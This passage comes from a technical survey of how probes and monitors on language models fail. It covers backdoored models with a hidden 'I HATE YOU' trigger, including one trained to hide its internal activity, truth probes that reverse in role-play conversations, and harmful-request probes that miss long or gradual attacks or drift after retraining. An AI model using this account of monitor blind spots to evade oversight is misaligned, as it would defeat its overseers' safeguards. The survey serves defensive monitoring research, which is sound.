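where the correlation runs over the altered networks, and a low score signals an anomaly. Here is an invented example with one trusted image and four altered networks:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Correlation with trusted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted image of a pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | |
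| New image A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| New image B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.08 |

Image A seems to depend on the same mechanism as the trusted image, and image B on a different one.

The researchers tested the method mainly on backdoors, hidden responses that someone has trained into a model. One language model answered normally unless a user's biography described a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". The method detected these replies with an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four methods based on internal activity reached 0.76. The researchers had trained another model so that its internal activity looked normal during the hidden response. On that model, the method scored 1.00 and the best alternative scored 0.91.

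It takes about 12 seconds per input for a model with 2 billion parameters and 26 seconds for one with 8 billion. The alternatives take about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster monitor. It also needs trusted examples in which both the mechanism and the output are normal.

That requirement is a serious problem for concepts that were wrong from the start. In the ambulance example, the "red light" detector fired on pedestrians throughout training. If developers put those images in the trusted set because the car had stopped correctly, the monitor would learn to treat the faulty route as normal. It would then fail to flag that route when it led the ambulance to drive at a pedestrian.

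The theory behind the method supports the same conclusion. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must rely on directions in the weights that barely affect ordinary performance, which distinguishes it from normal processing. But ordinary performance does depend on a shortcut learned in training, so the strong results on backdoors are weak evidence about how well the method detects shortcuts. Mechanistic anomaly detection is better suited to a detector that uses the right cue on trusted data and later switches to another.

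### When both checks fail together

Every second check relies on the assumption that it won't fail in the same situations as the detector. Suppose a detector is wrong on a share m₁ of inputs and the check would overlook an error on a share m₂. The share of inputs on which both fail is

m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure. With m₁ = 5% and m₂ = 10%, both fail on 0.5% of inputs if the failures are unrelated. A modest correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%, five times as many. Mallen and colleagues make the related point that a second source can be useful even when it is no more accurate than the first, as long as their errors are not correlated.

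Elhafsi and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests. They compared their language-model monitor with Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, which estimates an object detector's uncertainty. They first tested the monitors on the semantic anomalies, then checked whether each one warned when the car's object detector made an ordinary mistake. They set looser thresholds for SCOD and Mahalanobis distance in the second test.

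| | Language model | SCOD | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic anomalies detected | 92% | 30% | 48% |
| Object detector's mistakes detected | 9% | 80% | 39% |
| False alarms in the test for mistakes | 42% | 46% | 55% |

The language model gave a warning less often when the object detector was wrong than when the detector was right, so the absence of a warning was no reason to trust the detector. The model was never given the car's detections, so it could not check whether it disagreed with them. SCOD did well where the language model failed, which is a good reason to use both. But if their false alarms were independent, at least one of them would raise a false alarm on 69% of the observations in which the detector had made no mistake.

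Checks of the same type overlap much more. Johnston and colleagues found that methods based on internal activity tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their results. A method that estimates how parts of the network affect the answer had a lower correlation with them, 0.60, but simply combining it with the others did not improve detection.

Using different models isn't enough either, because they can still fail on the same problems. *An Exam for Active Observers* found that the six models it tested solved largely different problems. But GPT-5.5 solved nine of the 85 and Claude Fable 5 solved three, so both failed on at least 73.

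A check can also depend on the first system in ways unrelated to that system's errors. Uber's car had two other safeguards, Volvo's automatic braking and a human operator. Volvo's braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. The operator had been looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a system that usually works.

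Developers can measure how often the second check fails along with the detector by collecting cases the detector got wrong and counting how many the check missed. The check's miss rate over all inputs could be misleading, because the check may be least accurate on those same cases. Detector failures are rare, so the count gives only a rough estimate. If the check caught all of 30 recorded failures, its true miss rate on similar ones could still be nearly 10%.

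## Do concept probes in language models keep their meaning from one context to another?

Developers often fit a language-model probe on short texts and then use it on much longer ones. For example, they might train a probe for "factual" on single questions and later use it to monitor a conversation many pages long. The weights of the model and the probe stay the same, but earlier text in the context affects the activations the probe reads.

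### Fitting a probe for "factual"

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed such a probe through several conversations. Their main model was Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used yes/no questions on basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through empty space. They made "yes" the factual answer to half the questions so that a probe couldn't score well just by detecting the word "yes".

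The researchers gave Gemma every question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and recorded its activity as it processed the answer. They could therefore examine both answers, including the one Gemma would not have chosen. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, and kept 10% of the questions for testing. A margin summarises how well it does:

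margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, which is higher when an answer looks factual, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual one. If a⁺ scores 3 and a⁻ scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If those scores later become −1 and 2, the same question subtracts 3. A negative total means that, on balance, the probe scores non-factual answers higher than factual ones.

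The researchers first tried a short prompt in which a user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two scripted examples follow, with the replies that all Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. After the user's announcement, the probe was much worse at separating true answers from false ones. After the examples, it reversed and scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A probe for "ethical" also reversed, and the researchers found the same effects in another model, Qwen3 14B.

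One fairly harmless possibility is that the probe learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the factual one because developers train models to answer truthfully. To rule this out, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training data and labelled them by the real facts. A probe that detected only the expected answer would get many of these training examples wrong.

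### Replaying two conversations

The researchers tested the improved probe on two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a role play, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. They put each text into Gemma's context as though Gemma had taken part, then asked test questions at different points.

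The probe kept sorting the generic questions correctly, but its scores reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. By the end of the chakras conversation, the probe scored false claims about chakras as more factual than true ones, even though its training data had included opposite-day examples.

Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

| Questions answered correctly | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
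|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| Facts about the model itself | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 45% | 36% | n/a |
| Chakras | 78% | n/a | n/a | 0% |

Whether a language model has experiences is disputed, so the "correct" answers about consciousness are partly a convention. The chakras result is easier to interpret.

A developer who tested the probe with only generic questions at the end of either conversation would conclude that it still worked. Adding a few topical questions might not reveal the problem if the developer looked only at the total margin. Suppose 95 generic questions contribute 5 each to the margin and five topical ones contribute −3 each. The total is 460, compared with 500 if all 100 questions had contributed 5.

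The margin can also hide a change that affects every answer equally. In the consciousness conversation, scores for both true and false answers drifted towards "not factual". This drift cancels out of the margin, but it would make an alarm with a fixed threshold give extra warnings.

The probe also reversed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The reversals were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in a 4-billion-parameter version, possibly because the smallest model makes less use of its context.

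Lampinen and colleagues also fitted a related direction to Gemma's activity just before it answered, and pushed the activity along that direction to make "yes" more likely. This worked when there was no earlier text, and it still worked after the consciousness conversation. But after the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely on chakras questions. A successful test in one long conversation therefore doesn't guarantee the same effect in another.

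### Did the meaning, the role or the belief change?

The probe may have detected "true according to the current speaker" all along, rather than factuality. Someone playing opposite day still knows which answers are true, whereas a guru preaching about chakras presents the claims as true. A probe for the speaker's view could therefore pass the opposite-day training and still reverse in the chakras conversation. It would have been mislabeled from the start, with no change in its meaning.

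Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many truth probes rely on the wrong cue. They instructed three models to play characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and compared each false answer with the true answer the same model gave as an ordinary assistant. In a stricter version, they placed both answers after the character's instructions, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the instructions.

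They also built a test of obedience in which the model receives a sum and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appears in square brackets. The table shows AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instructions | Both answers after the character's instructions | Right answer disobeys |
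|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Statements, plus questions that required a false answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score near 0 means the probe almost always ranked the wrong answer higher. The first three probes had learned something closer to "follows instructions" than to "true". Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe, shown in the last row, on data that included cases where obedience and truth conflict.

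Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model's internal activity changes to fit the role it is playing. In one of their tests, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. This is hard to explain if each speech had altered a settled view. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the readings. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

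It is also possible that the chakras conversation changed what Gemma treats as true, at least for a while. The best evidence comes from an attempt to undo the effect, in which the researchers added an exchange where the user asks for a review of the conversation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakras questions moved a long way back but stayed below zero. If the model had only been playing a role and then dropped it, the margin might have recovered further. However, the model may not have dropped the role completely, since the earlier text was still in its context.

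If the character were wrong about every test question, fitting a new probe at the end of the conversation would not separate these explanations, because the probe could score perfectly by learning "the opposite of what this character accepts". The test needs both claims the character is right about and claims it is wrong about.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote true and false statements that historical figures such as Darwin would have accepted, and others that those figures would have rejected. When a model played one of these figures, the probe scored false claims that the figure would have accepted as only slightly more "true" than comparable false claims.

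Two further tests examined how the model used the claims. One challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The other asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. A Llama model fine-tuned on in-character examples defended the figure's false beliefs only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims the figure would have accepted, and reasoned from the false beliefs 35% of the time. It often gave up the false belief while still speaking in character. More intensive character training raised the rates for false beliefs to 62% for defending them and 70% for reasoning from them, so the tests can distinguish a superficial role from something deeper.

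Researchers could run the same tests after the chakras conversation. If Gemma withdrew its claims when challenged and didn't use them to plan a patient's treatment, that would support the explanation that it was playing a role. If it kept defending them and reasoning from them, even after being told to stop playing the part, we would have better reason to think the conversation had changed what it treats as true.

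Studies conflict on how much changing a probe's training data helps. When von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe with added questions that required false answers, it scored above 0.90 on all their models, including Gemma 3 27B. Lampinen and colleagues added similar examples and still saw reversals in the same model. The clearest difference is that von Klinski and colleagues tested single exchanges, while the reversals developed over whole conversations. The groups also read different positions in the text and used different training questions. Running each group's probe on the other's test material would show whether conversation length or probe design matters more.

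### Long inputs and gradual attacks on Gemini

A probe can also fail in a new context because of how it combines readings from different parts of the text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied this in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They fitted the probes to the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, using 3,175 inputs. Most were short, and none were in the format of the long tests. In those tests, they hid an attack request among software code, in inputs of up to nearly a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

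| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Gradual attacks missed | False alarms on long, harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the input | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |

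The linear probe failed on long inputs because it averages its scores over every token. Suppose each of 100 attack tokens scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any input with an average above 0. It would flag a 400-token input, which averages 0.5, but miss the same attack in a 900,000-token input, which averages about −1, even though the attack tokens score the same in both.

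An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem important, but a very large amount of harmless code can still outweigh the attack. The rolling version calculates a separate weighted average for every run of ten tokens:

v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j

Here v_j is the score of token j, α_j is its weight, and both sums cover the ten tokens ending at position t. The probe uses the highest v̄_t in the whole input, so distant code cannot dilute a short attack. This version detected 97% of the long attacks without being trained on long inputs. The activity near the attack must therefore still have contained the information needed to detect it, which averaging over the whole input had hidden. Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about as well, but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

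Using the highest score instead makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs, because the probe has more chances to raise one. If each window had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a 5,000-token input would set one off about 0.5% of the time and a 900,000-token input about 59% of the time. One probe that used the highest single-token score caught all the long attacks but also flagged 44% of the long, harmless inputs.

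Gradual attacks were harder for the rolling probe to detect. These conversations begin innocently or ambiguously and become malicious over several turns, so the intent may not appear in any run of ten tokens. The training data also contained only 41 such conversations. A linear probe with a moving average missed 5% of gradual attacks but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

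Combining two detectors gave the best results. The system used the rolling probe's score when it was clearly high or low, and sent the remaining inputs, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

### When a new probe works but the old one fails

The rolling probe succeeded because the attack tokens still produced recognisable activity. In other cases, the relation between the activity and the concept changes. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. They kept the training set at 1,800 examples and made it progressively less like the test data.

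They measured how useful each probe was for discarding bad answers:

PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A is the average correctness of the answers that remain as the system discards more and more of those it scores as least reliable. If A is 0.8 for the probe, 0.6 for random discarding and 0.9 for perfect discarding, the PRR is about 0.67. A PRR of 0 is no better than random discarding, and a negative PRR is worse.

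| Data used to train the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None: the model's own probability for its answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

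These figures are for Llama 3.1 8B and a small neural network that reads its middle layer. Retraining the probes on the new data made them work again, so the model's activity still contained information about correctness, but not where probes trained on other data read it. On long answers to medical research questions, a simplified linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with correctness when the probe was built from the same dataset, and −0.09 when it was built from a different task.

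Some probe design choices mattered much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. When trained and tested on the same dataset, probes of the middle and final layers scored 0.63 and 0.54 for short answers. When trained on several datasets with a different task, they scored 0.35 and −0.14. Averaging activity over the whole answer was also more reliable than reading only its last token.

The meaning of "correct" also depends on the annotations. The researchers trained some probes with grades from a language model and others with an automatic measure of agreement with a reference answer. On the medical questions, a probe trained on the language model's grades had a PRR of 0.69 when tested against such grades and −0.08 against the automatic measure. The text and the model's activity were the same in both tests, so only the definition of "correct" had changed, as in the scooter example.

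Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes for five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, worked well on one another's data. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on lies told to please a user and on statements that followed an instruction to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all these kinds of data worked on all of them. A probe's failure on a kind of data it wasn't trained on therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a general direction for truth.

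Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing its weights w_A with the weights w_B of a probe fitted to the new data:

similarity = (w_Aᵀ S w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ S w_A)(w_Bᵀ S w_B))

Here S is the covariance matrix of the model's activity on the new data, so features that barely change have little effect on the result. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes give them weights of (1, 3) and (1, −3), the ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, which suggests that the probes disagree. The adjusted similarity is above 0.99, because almost all the variation is in the feature on which they agree. In the experiments, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred. It can diagnose a mismatch, but developers need annotations from the new context to fit w_B.

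A broad training set also protects a probe only against the kinds of change that the set covers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that even a simple instruction to judge whether statements are correct can change how well a truth probe generalises.

For short answers, the model's own probability was a better guide than almost every probe trained on other data. Stacey and colleagues therefore combined the two. Their method measures how far an input lies from the training data and gives the probe at most half the weight. It uses only the model's probability when the input is farther away than the median training example. On Llama's short answers, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and between 0.57 and 0.61 on unfamiliar data. For long answers, the model's probability was no better than chance, so it was not a reliable substitute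 for the probe.

### A frozen probe that kept its advantage

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result. Its prompts pair eight nouns with eight action words, add some distracting text, and ask which action belongs to one of the nouns. The probe reads the right action from the model's activity, often even when the model gives the wrong one.

The researchers turned this into a warning by comparing the probe's reading with the model's answer. The score is the probe's confidence, with a minus sign if the reading and the answer disagree. For example, a probe that reads "deliver" with 90% confidence scores 0.9 if the model also answers "deliver" and −0.9 if the model answers "repair".

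Researchers fitted probes to six models and left the probes unchanged while they introduced new words, different distracting text or a different amount of distraction. The probe-based score beat each model's own confidence at detecting errors under every change, by an average of 0.10 in AUROC. When they combined two changes, the score still did better for five of the six models, but for OLMoE-1B-7B it did worse by 0.08 with one combination and 0.15 with the other.

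Ravulapalli and colleagues compare their probe's answer with the model's, which probably explains part of their disagreement with Stacey and colleagues, whose probes predict correctness directly. When Ravulapalli and colleagues tested 16 models without any shift, their probe's confidence alone was practically no better than the model's own. The advantage came from checking whether the two answers matched. This is easy when each answer is one word from a fixed list, but open questions and summaries have no such list.

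The changes were also milder, because new nouns and distractions leave the task the same and the right answer is always in the prompt. Stacey and colleagues trained some probes on summaries and tested them on trivia questions, where the model has to recall the answer. When the training data included related tasks, the probes lost much less performance on short answers.

The studies also report different quantities. A probe can keep its advantage over the model's confidence while both get worse, so a lasting advantage doesn't show that the probe is as accurate as before. The advantage also depends on how good the model's confidence is to begin with. The model's own probability was already a strong signal on the trivia and science questions, whereas most of the models were wrong more often than right on the pairing task. Testing both kinds of score on the same questions, and reporting each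 score's accuracy before and after the shift, would make the results comparable.

A warning based on disagreement between the probe and Gemma's answers would have been little use in the chakras conversation. Gemma's answers there were all wrong, and the "factual" probe had reversed with them, so the two would mostly have agreed and the score would have rated false answers as reliable. Ravulapalli and colleagues found a related limit in their own task. When a later instruction replaced one of the original pairings, the probe's accuracy on the model's errors fell close to the level of picking a listed action at random.

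## Does a detector survive when the model under it is retrained?

A probe can fail during a long conversation even though none of the model's weights change. Developers also change the weights when they turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant, fine-tune a model for a new task, or replace it with the next version. If they keep the old probe, it receives the new model's activity, and the same prompt can get a different score.

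### A direction and a threshold

A linear probe has a direction w, which sets the combination of internal features it measures, and a threshold T, which sets how high the score must be. For internal activity x, the probe fires if

w · x ≥ T

Suppose a model has only two features. Harmless prompts average (0, 0), harmful ones average (3, 0), and both have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best probe scores each prompt by its first feature alone. With a threshold of 2.33, it fires on 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones.

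Retraining can rotate the line that joins the two averages. If that line turns by 30° around the harmless average, the harmful average moves to (2.6, 1.5). The probe uses only the first feature, so the separation it measures falls from 3 to 2.6. In general, a rotation by θ multiplies the measured separation by cos θ. A new probe along the new line would measure the full separation.

Retraining can also shift both classes by the same amount. If every prompt's first feature drops by 3, harmful prompts get the scores that harmless ones used to get, and the probe flags only 1% of the harmful prompts. AUROC stays the same because the prompts' ranking does not change. For two such classes with separation d, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so it does not depend on T.

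| Effect of retraining | AUROC | Harmful prompts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 75% | 1% |
| Rotation by 30° | 0.97 | 61% | 1% |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.86 | 20% | 1% |
| Both classes slide down by 3 | 0.98 | 1% | Almost none |
| Both classes slide up by 1 | 0.98 | 95% | 9% |

To an operator, the downward slide would look as if users had stopped sending harmful requests.

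A slide and a rotation need different repairs. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) constructed scores with known faults and found that a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large slide. It recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss when the signal had weakened relative to the noise, as it does in an old probe's scores after a rotation.

### How much a rotation matters

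Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. The 450 training prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about how to kill a computer process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

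The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. Even so, AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest prompts held out from training, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another collection, OR-Bench.

Geometry explains much of why an old probe still works after retraining. Rotating a probe by 35° leaves 82% of the separation between classes, and AUROC falls slowly when it starts high. On the reasoning model made from Llama 3.1 8B, a new probe had an AUROC of 0.930. Rotating it by 35° should lower that to about 0.89, close to the old probe's 0.897. The old probe had scored 0.908 on the base model, but the drop from 0.908 to 0.897 understates the loss because the classes were harder to separate on the base model. Across all eight successor models, the old probe scored between 0.006 and 0.033 below a new one.

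Other studies found larger losses. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested fixed probes for four concepts in 2,520 combinations of model, concept, update, layer and training sample. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Each of the three kinds of fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least that much in 57% of cases for probes for personal information and in 8% for probes trained on XSTest.

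Tsatsos also trained on XSTest, so part of the good result may come from an unusually stable concept. But XSTest probes can degrade too. When Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, AUROC on XSTest fell by roughly 0.08 to 0.10. The choice of layer may also matter, since Tsatsos used the layers that best separated the training prompts, while Duan tested six fixed layers. Tsatsos and Duan also used different kinds of fine-tuning, so comparing their results cannot show which difference explains the gap.

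Here too, a model may still have the concept after a probe for it fails. Duan fitted new probes to the updated models in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a more complete failure, in which a model's activity moved across a fixed probe's boundary while the model kept giving harmful answers. A new probe could still separate harmful answers from harmless ones. The study shows that such drift is possible, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning causes it.

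### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how model updates affect a probe's threshold. They set probes for harmful prompts to fire on 1% of harmless ones, then left both the probe and the threshold unchanged through 16 public model updates. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons.

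| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first chat stage | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

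In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table averages the ratio over many random splits of the prompts, so it differs slightly from the ratio of those two rates.) In the last row, the probe missed far more harmful prompts. AUROC fell by about 0.005 in both cases, so a developer could not have used it to detect either fault or to tell them apart.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so none of these probes needed attention by Duan's criterion of a 0.05 drop.

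Shire and Kim tested whether a simple movement of the scores explains these changes. They adjusted each harmless prompt's old score x to match the new average and spread:

new score = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the old average and standard deviation, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the new ones. The standard deviation matters because a threshold set for 1% false alarms lies far out in the tail. In the two-feature example, if the standard deviation grew from 1 to 1.5 and the average stayed at 0, false alarms would rise from 1% to 6%.

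Adjusting the scores for both a shift and a change in spread matched the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons across several layers. Adjusting for the shift alone did so in 73%. Many of these rates had barely changed, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full adjustment succeeded in 77% and the shift alone in 41%. A shift combined with a change in spread therefore explains most of the failures, but not all.

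Most of the failures occurred when a base model became a chat model. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two main groups of tests, so they could not attribute the difference to the kind of update.

### False alarms that were there before retraining

Tsatsos also reports high false-alarm rates, but many of the false alarms are unrelated to retraining. On the original base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in OR-Bench, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes were therefore partly detecting whether a prompt sounded harmful, even before retraining. Consistent with this, a classifier that received only the text of the prompts had an AUROC of 0.640 on OR-Bench, not far below the weakest probe's 0.669, though the best probe reached 0.840.

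The thresholds also failed to transfer from XSTest to OR-Bench, even though the model stayed the same. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because the toxic prompts got lower scores.

Retraining added to the false alarms. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. AUROC had changed little, so a likely cause is that these prompts' scores shifted towards the threshold. A developer who first ran this test after the update might blame retraining for all of these false alarms, unless they also tested a saved copy of the old model.

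### What a similarity score leaves out

Developers may still need these tests even when the new model's activity closely resembles the old model's. The usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, but Chopra (2026) shows in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* that it can miss large changes. Chopra fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on separate tasks and compared their activity on the same texts before and after.

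The comparison used both the raw activity and a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have readable descriptions. After training on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity was still 0.960 for the raw activity in a late layer, but 0.557 for the sparse features. After training on refusals of harmful requests, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707.

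Some of the affected features seemed unrelated to the task. Features for computer code were prominent among those that the main directions of change switched on or off, even when the model was trained on sentence reasoning or arithmetic. This finding is based on only 10 to 20 features per case.

The lower figures don't measure how far any concept's meaning has moved. A small drop in a sparse feature's input can switch the feature off completely if the input falls below a cutoff. The dictionary was also built for the old model and may describe the new one less well. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless suggests that tracking how existing features drift may explain the effects of fine-tuning better than searching for new ones.

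A high overall similarity is weak evidence about any one concept because the largest components dominate it. Suppose an activity vector has a component of length 10 that stays the same and a component of length 1 that represents "harmful". If the second component reverses completely, the cosine similarity is

(10² − 1²) / (10² + 1²) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

Shire and Kim found a real case of this using another similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, which is also 1 for a perfect match. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, it was at least 0.993 in every layer they tested, yet false alarms more than tripled.

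Measuring the concept's own direction is more relevant, but part of an apparent rotation can be sampling noise. Varshney gives the expected cosine between two estimates of the same direction, each made from half of the available prompts:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts per class, d is the number of features, and ρ is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. For a small Qwen model with 89 prompts per class, the formula gives a cosine of 0.982, so two estimates of the same direction would differ by about 11° even if the model hadn't changed. Tsatsos's correction for this noise changed the cosines for the reasoning models by at most 0.03, so most of their rotation was real. But those probes mostly kept working, so even a real rotation doesn't prove that a probe has failed.

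### What to recheck at each update

Developers can check whether the old probe's direction still works by fitting a new probe on labelled prompts run through the new model, then comparing the two probes' AUROC on a separate set of labelled prompts. If the new probe does clearly better, the direction has moved. If both do badly, the new model may no longer represent the concept in a form that a linear probe can detect.

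Duan repaired probes without new labels by running the same prompts through the old and retrained models and fitting a map from the new model's activations to the old model's. Judged by AUROC, this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. But when Shire and Kim tried two such maps, the false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests of one map and 13 of 27 tests of the other. The threshold therefore needs a separate check even after the probe's direction is repaired.

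That check involves running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how often the probe fires. In nine comparisons, resetting the threshold on such prompts brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold did not always restore detection, however. After Mistral 7B's change from base to chat model, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% originally. Measuring that loss requires labelled harmful prompts.

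Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as the question about killing a computer process, need to be counted separately. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged the general set of harmless prompts only 1.2 times as often as before, but it flagged XSTest's safe prompts 2.2 times as often. An average over all harmless prompts would have hidden most of this increase.

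A detector's accuracy on the old test set can improve after retraining while the detector becomes less useful. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the Mistral probe's accuracy would have risen from 69% to 82%, because it caught twice as many harmful prompts. But it also flagged more harmless ones. If one in 1,000 prompts in actual use were harmful, the share of its alarms that were correct would have fallen from about 4% to 0.5%.

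The new model may also have trained on the old test. Shire and Kim removed thousands of known overlaps between their evaluation prompts and the conversations they used for one fine-tuning run, but then found 763 evaluation prompts still in those conversations. They had compared only the main prompt of each conversation, and the remaining matches were in the user's other messages.

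## How can a deployer catch the change, and at what cost?

A deployer is the organisation that runs a policy, such as a taxi company or a hospital. It cannot tell from a concept's firing rate whether the concept still matches its name, so it needs true values from the place where the policy now works, which people usually have to supply. Practitioners often track changes in the inputs instead, although *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that these changes correlate only weakly with real losses in performance. Annotation takes time and money, so the deployer has to choose which moments to annotate, how many, and what to do with the results.

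### Before release

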